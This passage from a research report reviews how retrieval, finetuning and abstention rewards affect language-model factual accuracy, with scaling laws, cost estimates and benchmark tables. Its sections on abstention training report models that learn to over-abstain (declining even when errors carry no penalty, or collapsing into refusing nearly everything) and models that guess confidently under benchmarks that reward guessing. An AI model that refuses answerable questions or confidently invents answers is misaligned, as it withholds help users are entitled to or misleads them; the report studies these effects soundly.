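Fang and colleagues calculated multipliers only for MMLU. A multiplier for SimpleQA would be very large and very uncertain, since it would depend on how a curve that starts near zero eventually rises. For a rough comparison, Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4% on the FACTS memory test. The questions are different, but a small model with a good datastore seems to reach about the same factual accuracy that a leading model of late 2025 reached from memory.

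Text that is much less useful for pretraining can be just as useful for retrieval. Fang and colleagues cite a comparison in which models pretrained on two large web collections, DCLM and FineWeb-Edu, scored 53.4% and 42.9% on MMLU. Llama scored 76.4% with DCLM as its datastore and 76.6% with FineWeb-Edu.

### A scaling law that includes the datastore

Fang and colleagues added retrieval to finished models. A developer with a fixed amount of text might instead ask how much of it to train on and how much to put in the datastore. Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, trained models with 30 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens of web text. They gave each model datastores of different sizes, up to 20 billion tokens, and supplied five passages per question. Then they fitted this law to the results on each of nine tests:

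L(N, D, R) = A n^(−α) + B d^(−β) + L₀ − C n^(−δ) s^(−ζ) log(1 + η r).

- N is the number of parameters, D the number of pretraining tokens and R the number of tokens in the datastore. The letters n, d and r are the same quantities in billions, and s is the number of pretraining tokens per parameter, D/N, divided by ten.
- L is the loss on the correct answer, which is the negative logarithm of its probability, averaged over its characters.
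- L₀ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and pretraining text.
- A and α determine how much loss comes from limited size and how quickly it shrinks as the model grows. B and β do the same for pretraining text.
- C (here a constant, not compute) sets the overall benefit of retrieval, and η sets how quickly the benefit builds up as the datastore grows.
- δ and ζ determine how the benefit changes with model size and with pretraining per parameter. If they are positive, larger and more heavily trained models benefit less.

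Without a datastore, r is zero and the last term disappears, leaving an ordinary scaling law. When Singh and colleagues held back some of the results and predicted them from the rest, the average error was 6.3%. It rose to 11% when they held back all the results for a model size, mostly because the smallest model's results were hard to predict.

On Natural Questions, δ is 0.604. Suppose a model with 1 billion parameters and one with 3 billion have the same number of training tokens per parameter and the same datastore. The law then gives

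3^(−0.604) ≈ 0.52,

so the larger model's loss falls by about half as much as the smaller model's when they start to use retrieval. More pretraining has a similar effect. With ζ = 0.258, ten times as many tokens per parameter leaves 10^(−0.258) ≈ 55% of the benefit.

A small datastore supplied most of the benefit. In the median case, a model got 91% of its largest observed gain from a datastore with one token per parameter, or a billion tokens for a billion-parameter model. The law is consistent with both this result and that of Shao and colleagues, whose scores were still rising at 1.4 trillion tokens. The best fit for η was always a million, the highest value that Singh and colleagues allowed. With this value, the logarithm is 13.8 for a billion tokens, 16.8 for 20 billion and 21.1 for 1.4 trillion. If the law holds that far, a datastore of 1.4 trillion tokens gives only about 1.5 times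 the improvement of one with a billion.

### Tokens saved by retrieval

Singh and colleagues also calculated how many tokens of pretraining each token in the datastore replaces:

tokens saved = (D′ − D) / R,

where D′ is the amount of pretraining text with which a plain model of the same size would reach the same loss. If a model with 20 billion tokens of pretraining and a datastore of 1 billion matches a plain model with 24 billion, each token in the datastore saves four.

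Once a model had been trained on about 5 tokens per parameter (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 6.4), each token stored for retrieval saved more than one token of pretraining. Below that threshold, a model is still learning the basics of language, so more training probably helps it more than retrieval does. Nearly all models in practical use are far above the threshold. The 8-billion-parameter model that Morris and colleagues mention was trained on almost 1,900 tokens per parameter, though this is well outside the range Singh and colleagues tested.

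The savings vary too much between tests to serve as a general exchange rate. At about ten tokens per parameter, each stored token saved 2.7 pretraining tokens on Natural Questions and 1,217 on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. The CommonsenseQA figure is so high because pretraining helps little on that test (β = 0.087), not because retrieval helps hundreds of times more. Reducing the part of the loss due to limited text by a tenth takes 3.4 times as much text on CommonsenseQA, compared with 1.35 times on Natural Questions, so almost any improvement from retrieval is equivalent to a huge number of pretraining tokens. The saving can also be high when the benefit is small, because a nearly saturated model gains little from either method.

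For the three largest models, retrieval kept 72–92% of its benefit when the datastore contained text from the model's own training data instead of new text. The advantage of new text was largest for models with little pretraining and generally approached zero as pretraining increased. Together with Fang and colleagues' results, this is good evidence that retrieval helps with knowledge that appeared in a model's training data but that the model can't reliably use. It also fits Lu and colleagues' finding that models need many repetitions to memorize a fact.

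### Likelihood and accuracy point in opposite directions

So far, the law has described the probability of the correct answer, and by this measure small models usually benefit most. But when Singh and colleagues fitted the same law to the error rate on six multiple-choice tests, δ and ζ were negative on all six, meaning that larger and more heavily trained models gained more correct answers from retrieval.

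On ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, ζ was 0.101 for loss and −0.474 for errors. With ten times as much pretraining per parameter, the benefit would therefore shrink by about a fifth when measured by loss but triple when measured by accuracy.

A hypothetical example shows how both can be true. Suppose retrieval raises a small model's probability for the right answer from 1% to 5%, while its most likely wrong answer stays at 12%. The right answer is now five times as likely, but the model still chooses the wrong one. Suppose a large model goes from 28% to 33% on the right answer, with its most likely wrong answer at 30%. That is a relative increase of less than a fifth, but it is enough to make the model choose correctly. Singh and colleagues' analysis supports this explanation, since the pattern reversed when they measured the right answer's probability relative to the other options.

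For truthfulness, accuracy matters more than likelihood, because users see the answer and not its probability. Singh and colleagues could not fit a scaling law for accuracy on Natural Questions or SimpleQA, because their models' error rates on both benchmarks barely changed. The 3-billion-parameter model's smaller gain in likelihood is therefore no reason to think that a larger reader would use the same datastore less effectively.

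### What finetuning is worth

No experiment like Fang and colleagues' measures the multiplier for finetuning a model to be truthful. Davidson and colleagues instead estimated multipliers from published results for a range of methods, most of which came out above 5. Four of them bear on factual questions or on predicting text with retrieval:

| Method | Test | Multiplier | One-time compute, as a share of pretraining |
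|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT, choosing the best of several answers | TruthfulQA | More than 220 | About 0.02% |
| InstructGPT | TruthfulQA | More than 130 | About 0.3% |
| Toolformer, finetuned to use search and other tools | Factual questions | More than 20 | About 0.1% |
| Retrieval layers added to a pretrained model | Predicting Wikipedia text | More than 43 | Under 3.3% |

The two TruthfulQA figures are large mostly because of which models were available. Davidson and colleagues looked for a small model that used the method and beat the largest plain model, then took the ratio of their training compute. The smallest InstructGPT had 1.3 billion parameters and the largest GPT-3 had 175 billion, so the result is "more than 130". GPT-3 had hardly improved with size on this test, so almost any improvement from the method would have produced the same figure. The smallest InstructGPT was only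 about 3 points ahead of the largest GPT-3 in true and informative answers. Davidson and colleagues warn that a high multiplier may mean only that additional compute doesn't help.

A family of models that did improve with size should give a more meaningful estimate. In *How Far Can Camels Go?*, finetuning the smallest Llama 1 model on Open Assistant data added 17.3 points on TruthfulQA, while going from the smallest base model to the largest, about nine times the size, added 7.6. If every ninefold increase in size adds the same number of points, finetuning was worth about 160 times the parameters. But Meta's own tests of the same two base models show a rise of 21.3 points, and at that rate finetuning was worth only about 6 times the parameters. These estimates are too far apart to support much more than the conclusion that finetuning on good conversations was worth more than a modest increase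 in size.

The compute estimates are also rough. Davidson and colleagues estimate that InstructGPT's finetuning used 0.31% of pretraining compute, but OpenAI's published figures give 1.8%. By either figure, finetuning takes little compute compared with pretraining.

More recently, *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, by the research group Epoch AI, applied the same method to training that teaches models to reason before answering. Its central estimate was that this training is worth about a 10-fold increase in training compute, with a range from 1 to 100. Part of that gain comes from the models writing far more text per question. For Anthropic's Claude models, Epoch AI attributed roughly half of the gain to the training and half to the longer reasoning.

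That figure comes from maths and science tests and does not apply to factual knowledge. Reasoning usually helped little in Li's test of obscure facts. *Thomson* (2026), a report on further training of the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, reports a similar exception. The newly trained model averaged 71.9 over four groups of tests with a single pass, while the original model averaged 71.2 with about four times the computation per query. But on factuality the gap was only 0.1 points.

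### What each method costs

A multiplier compares training runs, but a developer also pays for data, storage and every answer. Emadi writes the lifetime cost of a system as

development + updates + cost of answering each query, added up over all queries,

and points out that Fang and colleagues' multiplier is not a saving on this total. The table sets some typical costs side by side. The larger model is the plain one that would match Fang and colleagues' 77.8-billion-parameter model with retrieval on MMLU. At 20 training tokens per parameter, it would need about 132 billion parameters.

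| Method | Human labels | One-time compute | Storage | Cost per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger plain model | None | 1.4 × 10^24 more operations | About 54 GB more, at one byte per parameter | 1.7 times as much for each token |
| Finetuning, as in InstructGPT | 13,000 demonstrations and rankings for 33,000 prompts | Under 2% of pretraining | None | Unchanged if answers stay the same length |
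| Finetuning to browse, as in WebGPT | 6,200 demonstrations and 21,500 comparisons | About 0.02% of pretraining | None, because it uses a public search engine | Up to 100 browsing commands per attempt |
| One search of 20 billion tokens | None | 3.2 × 10^20 operations | Up to 84 GB | About 4,500 more tokens to read |
| One search of 64 billion passages | None | Encoding every passage once | 5.6 TiB for the vectors alone | About 480 more tokens, plus the search |
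| An agent that explores files | None | Little or none | The documents | 226,000 to 343,000 tokens |

Singh and colleagues used the smaller datastore. Encoding it took 3.2 × 10^20 operations because their encoder had 8 billion parameters, more than any of the models it was used with. For the 3-billion-parameter model, this was about a quarter of the compute used for pretraining. The 30-million-parameter model had a much smaller datastore, but encoding it took twelve times as much compute as pretraining the model. The token savings that Singh and colleagues report therefore do not necessarily reduce total compute.

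Reading the passages takes little compute per query, but the total grows with the number of queries. For the 1-billion-parameter model, Singh and colleagues estimate about 1.2 × 10^13 additional operations per query. Over a million queries, that equals 2% of the compute used for pretraining, so after about 50 million queries, retrieval has used as much compute as the whole pretraining run.

Searching once per question can be very cheap. *The Commercial Tax* (2026) reports that answering from five passages with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, costs $0.05 to $0.12 per thousand queries. Using ten passages costs nearly twice as much. Elaborate indexes can be much more expensive. Some systems use a language model to turn the documents into a graph of linked facts before anyone asks a question. At the rates in the same paper, even two low-cost versions would cost $350,000 to $430,000 per terabyte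 of text.

Using an agent shifts computation from building the index to answering each query. In *BM25 Wins at Scale* (2026), a single keyword search per question scored 74.7 and used 2.9 million tokens over 500 questions. An agent that explored the files itself scored 2.7 points higher, at 77.4, but used 112.8 million tokens, 39 times as many. On much larger collections, the agent's accuracy fell, and it often used up its budget before finding an answer.

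### When many queries favor a larger model

Retrieval avoids a large payment for training but adds a small one to every query, so a larger model can become cheaper if enough people use it. Processing a token takes roughly two operations per parameter. Let a question have *q* tokens, the passages *p* and the answer *a*. A small model with N parameters then needs about 2N(q + p + a) operations with retrieval, and a larger plain model with M parameters needs 2M(q + a). The larger model is cheaper per query if

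M / N < 1 + p / (q + a).

*RAGO* (2025), a study of how to run retrieval systems efficiently, assumes 32 tokens for the question, 480 for the passages and 256 for the answer. The passages raise the total from 288 tokens to 768, so a plain model takes less compute per query if it is less than 2.67 times as large as the model that uses retrieval.

If developers train on 20 tokens per parameter, compute grows with the square of model size, so the ratio of the larger model's size to the smaller one's, M / N, is the square root of the multiplier. Fang and colleagues' multiplier of 2.88 means a model 1.7 times as large, and their average of 4.86 means one 2.2 times as large. Both ratios are below the break-even ratio of 2.67, so the larger model would be cheaper to run on questions like those in MMLU. Retrieval would be cheaper only if the multiplier were above about 7.1.

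With retrieval, the 77.8-billion-parameter model takes about 1.2 × 10^14 operations per query, while the larger, equivalent plain model takes 7.6 × 10^13. The plain model saves 4.4 × 10^13 operations per query but needs an additional 1.38 × 10^24 for training, so it uses less compute overall only after about 32 billion queries. A service with a billion queries a day would reach that threshold in about a month, while a company's internal help desk never would. If the system retrieves 4,500 tokens instead of 480, the threshold falls to about 2 billion queries. If the true multiplier is 4 instead of 2.88, it rises to about 70 billion.

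The calculation leaves out the cost of searching, which would favor the larger model further, and the cost of keeping facts up to date, which would favor retrieval. It also covers only one way to improve a plain model. Another is to train it for longer, and Emadi describes work by Sardana and colleagues in which this is cheaper than training a larger model if the model will be heavily used.

For obscure facts, by contrast, a plain model would have to be many times larger to match one with retrieval. *RAGO* compares an 8-billion-parameter model that searches 64 billion passages with a plain 70-billion-parameter model, assuming that retrieval can make up for a tenfold difference in size. In simulations, the smaller model needed 3.2 times fewer operations per query, but each chip could serve only 1.5 times as many queries because search was the bottleneck. Replacing the 8-billion-parameter model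 with a 1-billion-parameter one did not increase the number of queries served, so for a developer already paying for such a large search system, a moderately larger model adds almost nothing to the cost.

### What forecasts from training compute miss

Forecasters often predict AI capabilities from future training compute, which doesn't account for the effect of adding a datastore. In Fang and colleagues' experiment, a Llama model answered 1.5% of SimpleQA correctly without a datastore and 74.0% with one, with no change in training compute. More than 13 percentage points of that gain depended on how well the text of Wikipedia had been extracted.

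The forecast can also miss the effect of finetuning, which usually adds less compute than the margin of error in estimates of pretraining compute. For example, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5 because it concentrated on training a smaller model further after pretraining.

Some forecasts account for better methods by estimating how quickly the compute needed for a given ability falls. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of about tenfold a year, with an 80% range from twofold to 50-fold, but warns that existing estimates don't fully capture training after pretraining. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) includes this later training and estimates a 16-fold to 60-fold fall each year, compared with about threefold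 in an older estimate for pretraining alone.

These rates describe general ability, so forecasts of truthfulness based on them can be too high or too low. Li found that knowledge of obscure facts at a fixed model size had barely improved in nearly three years. A forecaster who assumed that the compute needed to know those facts fell tenfold every year would expect far too much from small models answering from memory. The same models do much better with a datastore, so a forecast for them that ignored search would be far too low. Forecasts of factual accuracy should therefore treat models with and without search separately, and for models with search they should include the quality of the text and of the search engine as well as compute.

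Neither kind of forecast predicts how often a model will say something false, because that also depends on whether its developer rewards it for guessing. Davidson and colleagues recommend testing models with the best available enhancements and treating the results as a lower bound on what the models can do, because somebody may later find a cheap way to improve them. A poor truthfulness score calls for the same caution, because a little finetuning might raise it.

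## Whether finetuning yields more true answers or only fewer answers

Finetuning can raise a model's truthfulness without producing a single extra correct answer, because an abstention counts as truthful.

Earlier results are mixed. Finetuning on OpenAI's demonstrations for InstructGPT nearly doubled the largest model's share of true answers, but almost all the additional true answers were uninformative. Factuality preference training added correct facts to biographies and removed errors. Finetuning may also make models less truthful when developers use it to teach new facts.

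### Why a pretrained model makes things up

Kalai and colleagues prove their lower bound on errors by comparing writing with a simpler task, which is sorting statements into valid ones and errors when there are equal numbers of each. Any language model can do this sorting if we count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. They show that

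err ≥ 2 × (share sorted wrongly) − |V| / |E| − δ.

Here err is the probability that the model writes an error, and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures poor calibration as the difference between how often the model writes statements above the cut-off and how often those statements occur in the training text.

If the training text never mentions somebody's birthday, nothing distinguishes the right date from the other 364. Sorting is then close to a coin toss, and a share of one half on the right-hand side means that nearly everything the model writes about such birthdays is wrong. For arbitrary facts in general, the bound becomes

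err ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N) / √N − δ,

with a probability of at least 99%. N is the number of training examples, s is the share of them whose question appears with an answer exactly once, and m is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. With 100 million examples about birthdays, of which a fifth appear once, this gives 0.2 − 0.005 − 0.015 = 0.18, so a well-calibrated model gets at least 18% wrong.

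Pretraining keeps the miscalibration δ small, because a model with a large δ could lower its loss by rescaling its probabilities. Finetuning doesn't have to keep δ small, so it can train the model to abstain instead of giving a wrong birthday. But it can't supply a birthday that appears in neither the pretraining text nor the finetuning data.

### What a wrong answer should cost

Developers often choose between versions of a model by benchmark scores, and most benchmarks discourage models from abstaining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) examined ten influential benchmarks in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the later version in *Nature*. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth might score it below an answer with factual errors.

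Their alternative is the confidence target *t* introduced earlier, under which a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t). If the model's answer has a probability *p* of being right, answering is worth

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

on average, which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. (The 2025 preprint misprints this as 2.) Answering at 60% confidence is then worth 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should abstain. At 80% confidence it is worth 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so the model should answer.

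If only the grader knows about a penalty, the model can't use it to decide when to guess, so Kalai and colleagues want the prompt to state the penalty. They tested two OpenAI models on SimpleQA with the ordinary prompt, and then with an instruction to make their best guess.

| Model and prompt | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, ordinary | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
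| GPT-5-mini, ordinary | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

With the ordinary prompt, the older model looks more knowledgeable. When both models have to guess, the newer one, GPT-5-mini, is slightly ahead, and the two make about the same number of errors. Nearly all of GPT-5-mini's advantage in truthfulness therefore comes from abstaining. The questions it abstained on were mostly ones it would have got wrong, since it answered fewer than one in ten of them correctly when it had to.

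Larger models also guess too readily. Kalai and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 each question twice, and replaced the answer with an abstention if the two responses disagreed. This lowered accuracy by 3 to 13 percentage points and wrong answers by 10 to 32 points. When the prompt specified a penalty of 3 or 9 points per error, all four models scored below zero without this check, which is worse than if they had answered nothing.

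Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely state a confidence target. A test that states one may therefore provide little evidence of how a model behaves when nobody mentions the penalty for an error.

In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used the rule as a training reward. They finetuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on maths problems, with a random target in each prompt and the matching penalty for errors. The model learned to abstain more but hardly took the target into account, and it abstained too often even when the target was 0 and errors carried no penalty. They suggest that the changing targets made the training signal too noisy. This is evidence against one way of training on the rule, at least for a small model, but not against using the rule in tests. Kalai and colleagues' four larger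 models nearly always abstained more as the stated target rose.

### Rewarding abstention

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a simpler reward with one fixed target. They gave 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, which is the threshold rule with t = 0.5. For comparison, they trained the same models with a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else.

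The training algorithm has the model answer each question several times, then makes the responses that score above the group's average more likely. Suppose a group contains one wrong answer and one abstention. Under the two-way reward both score −1, so the model doesn't learn to prefer either. Under the three-way reward the abstention scores above average and becomes more likely. If a group contains two right answers and an abstention, the average three-way reward is 0.67 and the abstention scores below it. The three-way reward therefore encourages the model to abstain on questions it never gets right but discourages it from abstaining on ones it usually gets right.

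Wei and colleagues trained on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested on CRAG and three other sets. The table gives the average percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, in that order.

| Model | Before training | Two-way reward | Three-way reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion), no retrieval | 32.1 / 53.1 / 14.8 | 36.7 / 63.3 / 0.0 | 31.0 / 20.5 / 48.5 |
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion), no retrieval | 22.7 / 61.4 / 15.9 | 28.6 / 70.6 / 0.8 | 18.6 / 12.9 / 68.5 |
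| Llama 3.1, with retrieval | 37.7 / 54.1 / 8.2 | 52.2 / 47.7 / 0.1 | 44.4 / 18.8 / 36.8 |
| Qwen2.5, with retrieval | 38.6 / 46.5 / 14.9 | 47.9 / 50.1 / 2.0 | 37.6 / 14.6 / 47.8 |

Without retrieval, the three-way reward produced no net gain in right answers. It cut wrong answers by more than half, but only by turning them into abstentions, and Qwen2.5 also lost 4 points of accuracy. With retrieval, it raised Llama 3.1's accuracy by nearly 7 points. The two-way reward always produced the most right answers, but without retrieval it also produced more wrong answers than the models gave before training.

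The caution carried over to questions the models had not trained on, with fewer wrong answers on all three sets. On grade-school maths problems, which have little in common with CRAG, Llama 3.1's accuracy rose from 83.0% to 84.6%, and its abstentions rose only from 0.7% to 2.7%.

Supervised finetuning transferred much worse. Using a method called R-Tuning, Wei and colleagues had the model answer each training question 256 times and changed the label to "I don't know" if every answer was wrong. The resulting model abstained on 91% of the maths problems and solved 2%, so it had not learned when to abstain.

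Reinforcement learning can go wrong in the same way. *KARL* (2026) reports a pilot study in which the three-way reward made a model abstain so much early in training that it never recovered. Once every response in a group is an abstention, all of them get the same score, so the model has nothing to learn from. Wei and colleagues' models did not have this problem, so the outcome seems to depend on details of the training as well as on the reward.

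For models that search, *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) instead adjusts the reward for abstaining to each question. It estimates the probability *p* that the model will answer correctly, then sets the basic reward for abstaining at 1 − *p*. A right answer gets 1 and a wrong one gets 0. If *p* is 0.7, the average reward is 0.7 for answering and 0.3 for abstaining. If *p* is 0.2, the reward for abstaining is 0.8. The method also lowers the reward for abstaining when the model abstains too much during training, and raises it when the model abstains too little.

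### Rewarding accurate confidence

A developer can also leave the decision to abstain until later, and train the model to say how sure it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model give a confidence *q* between 0 and 1 with each answer. Their reward is

c − (q − c)²,

where *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose the answer has a 60% chance of being right. If the model claims to be certain, it earns 1 when right and −1 when wrong, or 0.2 on average. If it gives its confidence as 0.6, it earns 0.84 when right and −0.36 when wrong, or 0.36 on average. In general, the best the model can do with an answer of probability *p* is to report q = p, which earns p² on average. It therefore also pays to choose the answer most likely to be right, and the model can't gain by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a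 confidence of zero.

Wu and colleagues rescaled the threshold rule so that every score lies between −1 and 1, then averaged it over all targets from 0 to 1. The result is exactly Damani and colleagues' reward formula. Training with this reward therefore covers every target at once, and a user who wants t = 0.9 can discard answers with a stated confidence below 0.9.

Damani and colleagues trained on HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one of the two relevant paragraphs in a third of cases and both in another third. They also tested the models on six unfamiliar sets of questions on general knowledge, science and maths. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy.

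| Training | HotpotQA: right | HotpotQA: calibration error | Unfamiliar sets: right | Unfamiliar sets: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward for right answers and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Finetuning with either reward produced many more right answers on HotpotQA, and adding the confidence term lowered accuracy by less than a point. Some of the gain may only reflect learning the expected format, since answers had to match the reference exactly. On unfamiliar questions, accuracy hardly changed. Rewarding only right answers made the confidence figures worse on these questions. Adding the confidence term halved the error, but the remaining gap of 21 points is still too large to take the figures literally.

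Good calibration also does not guarantee useful abstentions. A model that gets 30% of questions right and always reports 30% confidence has a calibration error of zero, but its confidence gives no help in choosing which answers to withhold. Useful abstentions depend on how often a right answer gets a higher confidence than a wrong one, which would be 50% of the time by chance. For Damani and colleagues' model, this was 69% on HotpotQA and 68% on average on the unfamiliar sets, compared with 50% on both for the model trained only for right answers. At those rates, their model would still often withhold a right answer and keep a wrong one.

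### Do small models know their limits better?

Kalai and colleagues argue that a model does not need to be large to avoid false statements. A small model that knows no Māori can answer "I don't know" to any question in Māori, while a larger model that knows some Māori has to judge whether it knows enough to answer each question. Consistent with this argument, a one-billion-parameter model had the lowest hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience.

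Wu and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on maths problems to report its confidence. Its calibration error on SimpleQA was then about the same as those of Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it knew far fewer of the answers and had not been trained on factual questions. They also measured how much the ratio of right to wrong answers on hard maths problems improved when a model could abstain. On a logarithmic scale, the gain was 0.806 for their model and 0.207 for GPT-5.

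These results show that a small model can learn caution in one subject and carry it over to another. They are weaker evidence that small models are *better* at identifying which questions they can answer. On SimpleQA, a model that can answer very few questions can reach a low calibration error by reporting low confidence almost every time. The gain on maths problems compares each model with its own starting point, and a model that begins with many wrong answers has more to remove. The Māori example has the same limitation, because it concerns a subject in which the small model loses no correct answers by declining to respond. In subjects where it can answer some questions, it has to work out which ones, as the larger model does.

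*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for abstention reduce wrong answers without severely hurting performance, particularly in larger models.

### Teaching facts one question at a time

So far, finetuning has changed how models use what they know. Finetuning a model to add facts can make it less accurate on facts it already knew. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this on PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, with questions made from Wikidata, such as who founded a company or where a town is.

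They first asked the pretrained model each question 170 times, with varied prompts and some randomness. If the model never gave the right answer, they classed the fact as new to it, as they did for 36% of the facts. They then finetuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of new facts, and tested it on other questions. The model always answered, so any loss of accuracy meant more false answers.

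The model learned the new facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on other questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known facts and only a few of the new ones. With further training it learned the rest, and its accuracy on other questions fell. Across all the runs, a simple formula fitted well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U,

where K and U are the known and new facts that the model has learned, each as a share of the whole finetuning set. If half the set is new, going from U = 0 to U = 0.5 should cost about 4 points. In the actual experiment with a half-new set, accuracy fell from 43.0% at the best stopping point to 38.8% after 50 passes.

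The damage was worst when all the facts were new. On questions that the model had originally answered correctly with every prompt, its accuracy was 95.6% at the best stopping point and 55.8% after 50 passes. Long training alone did not cause this drop, because accuracy was 98.4% after 50 passes over well-known facts. The effect also appeared on kinds of questions that were not in the finetuning set, though it was less than half as strong.

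Wei and colleagues also tried supervised finetuning on correct answers, which raised Llama 3.1's share of wrong answers without retrieval from 53% to 75%. Part of the reason may be that the model learned to answer confidently about unfamiliar things, as Llama 2 seemed to do from biographies written with retrieval. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) also cites evidence that newly learned answers become more probable even in contexts where they are irrelevant, which could also help explain the increase.

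Gekhman and colleagues' results are more encouraging for facts that the model recalls with some prompts but not others. After finetuning on some of these facts, the model correctly answered 69.9% of questions about others of the same kind, compared with 60.1% after finetuning on well-known facts. The additional true answers came from knowledge the model had already stored.

They also tried replacing the answers to the new facts with "I don't know". The model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. As a share of all questions, right answers fell from 43.0% to 36.3%, and wrong answers from 57.0% to 22.4%. With this change, training for longer did not make the answers less accurate. The experiments cover a single model and short questions, but their results agree with those of *FLAME* on longer answers.

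### Teaching facts through many rewordings

Further training can teach facts if the text presents them in enough different ways. Yang, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Continued Pretraining*, started with 265 articles and short books, about 1.3 million tokens in all. Their method, EntiGraph, has two steps:

1. A language model lists the people, places, objects and ideas in a document.
2. It takes these two or three at a time and writes about how they are related in that document.

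For an article on dentistry, the second step might produce a passage on fluoride and tooth enamel, then another on fluoride and check-ups. GPT-4 generated 455 million tokens this way, 350 times the length of the original documents. Yang and colleagues then continued pretraining the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on this text, mixed with ordinary web text. They tested the model on 4,609 multiple-choice questions about the original documents, each with four options.

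| Llama 3 (8 billion) | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39.5% | 60.4% |
| After training on the documents themselves | 38.2% | – |
| After training on EntiGraph text | 56.2% | 62.6% |

Training on the original documents did not measurably improve the model's accuracy. Training on simple paraphrases helped, but less than training on the same amount of EntiGraph text. With EntiGraph, accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of text. Accuracy rose at the same rate, from a lower starting point, when a Llama model the same size as the trained model wrote the passages instead of GPT-4, so the gain did not come only from copying GPT-4's knowledge.

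Training on the documents produced more true answers, because a multiple-choice test gives no credit for abstaining. Adding it to retrieval raised the score by only 2.3 points. If the two gains had added up, the score with both would have been about 77%, so training and retrieval are mostly substitutes on these questions. Retrieval found the right document for 99.6% of the questions, which left little for training to supply. Training alone gives 80% of the benefit of retrieval at a much higher initial cost, and makes most sense when searching for every question is impractical.

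Gekhman and colleagues' warning may not apply to EntiGraph. They repeated each new fact in one form, as a question with a short answer, while EntiGraph surrounds each fact with related ones. When Yang and colleagues asked for longer summaries of the documents from memory, the EntiGraph model added more of the main points and only a few more false claims, while the model trained on the original documents added mostly false claims. But the tests covered only the new documents, so they can't rule out more errors on other subjects.

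### Which abstentions are worth having

The evidence that finetuning yields new true answers is strongest when the model can draw on facts it has partly learned, retrieved passages or a large amount of text about the subject. When a model has to answer from memory and training rewards abstention, it becomes more truthful almost entirely by abstaining more. The value of those abstentions depends on how many replace answers that would have been right.

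We can estimate this share by comparing two versions of a model. If one version gives *a* percentage points fewer right answers and *b* points fewer wrong answers than the other, then about a / (a + b) of its additional abstentions replaced right answers. The last two rows of the table come from an experiment in which Wei and colleagues changed the reward for abstaining but kept the rewards for right and wrong answers at 1 and −1.

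| Change | Right answers lost | Wrong answers avoided | Share that would have been right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini: free to abstain instead of told to guess | 5.8 points | 55.9 points | 9% |
| Llama 3.1 without retrieval: three-way instead of two-way reward | 5.7 points | 42.8 points | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 with retrieval: three-way instead of two-way reward | 7.8 points | 28.9 points | 21% |
| PaLM 2-S: "I don't know" as the label for new facts | 6.7 points | 34.6 points | 16% |
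| Llama 3.1 on CRAG, with retrieval: abstention reward raised from −0.5 to 0 | 1.1 points | 7.5 points | 13% |
| Llama 3.1 on CRAG, with retrieval: abstention reward raised from 0 to 0.5 | 6.1 points | 3.6 points | 63% |

By the threshold rule, a set of abstentions is an improvement if this share is below *t*. Every change in the table except the last meets this condition, even for a user who minds a wrong answer only a third as much as they value a right one (*t* = 0.25). Most of the answers that the last change turned into abstentions were right, so it is an improvement only for a user who minds a wrong answer at least 1.7 times as much as they value a right one.

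How readily a model should abstain therefore depends on its use. Kalai and colleagues contrast an invented meaning for an acronym, which does little harm, with an invented capacity limit for an elevator. Training with a single reward for abstention makes the model apply one compromise to both cases. Training a model to report its confidence avoids this, because the people an error would harm can decide how much confidence to require.

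## When retrieval fails: small models and unreliable sources

A small model that abstains well makes few false statements but answers few questions. Retrieval might fix this, because a model that can look facts up shouldn't need to memorize them. In 2022, for example, a 2.7-billion-parameter model given one Wikipedia paragraph per question beat GPT-3, which was 65 times as large. But retrieval works only if the model can find the answer in the passages and the passages are true.

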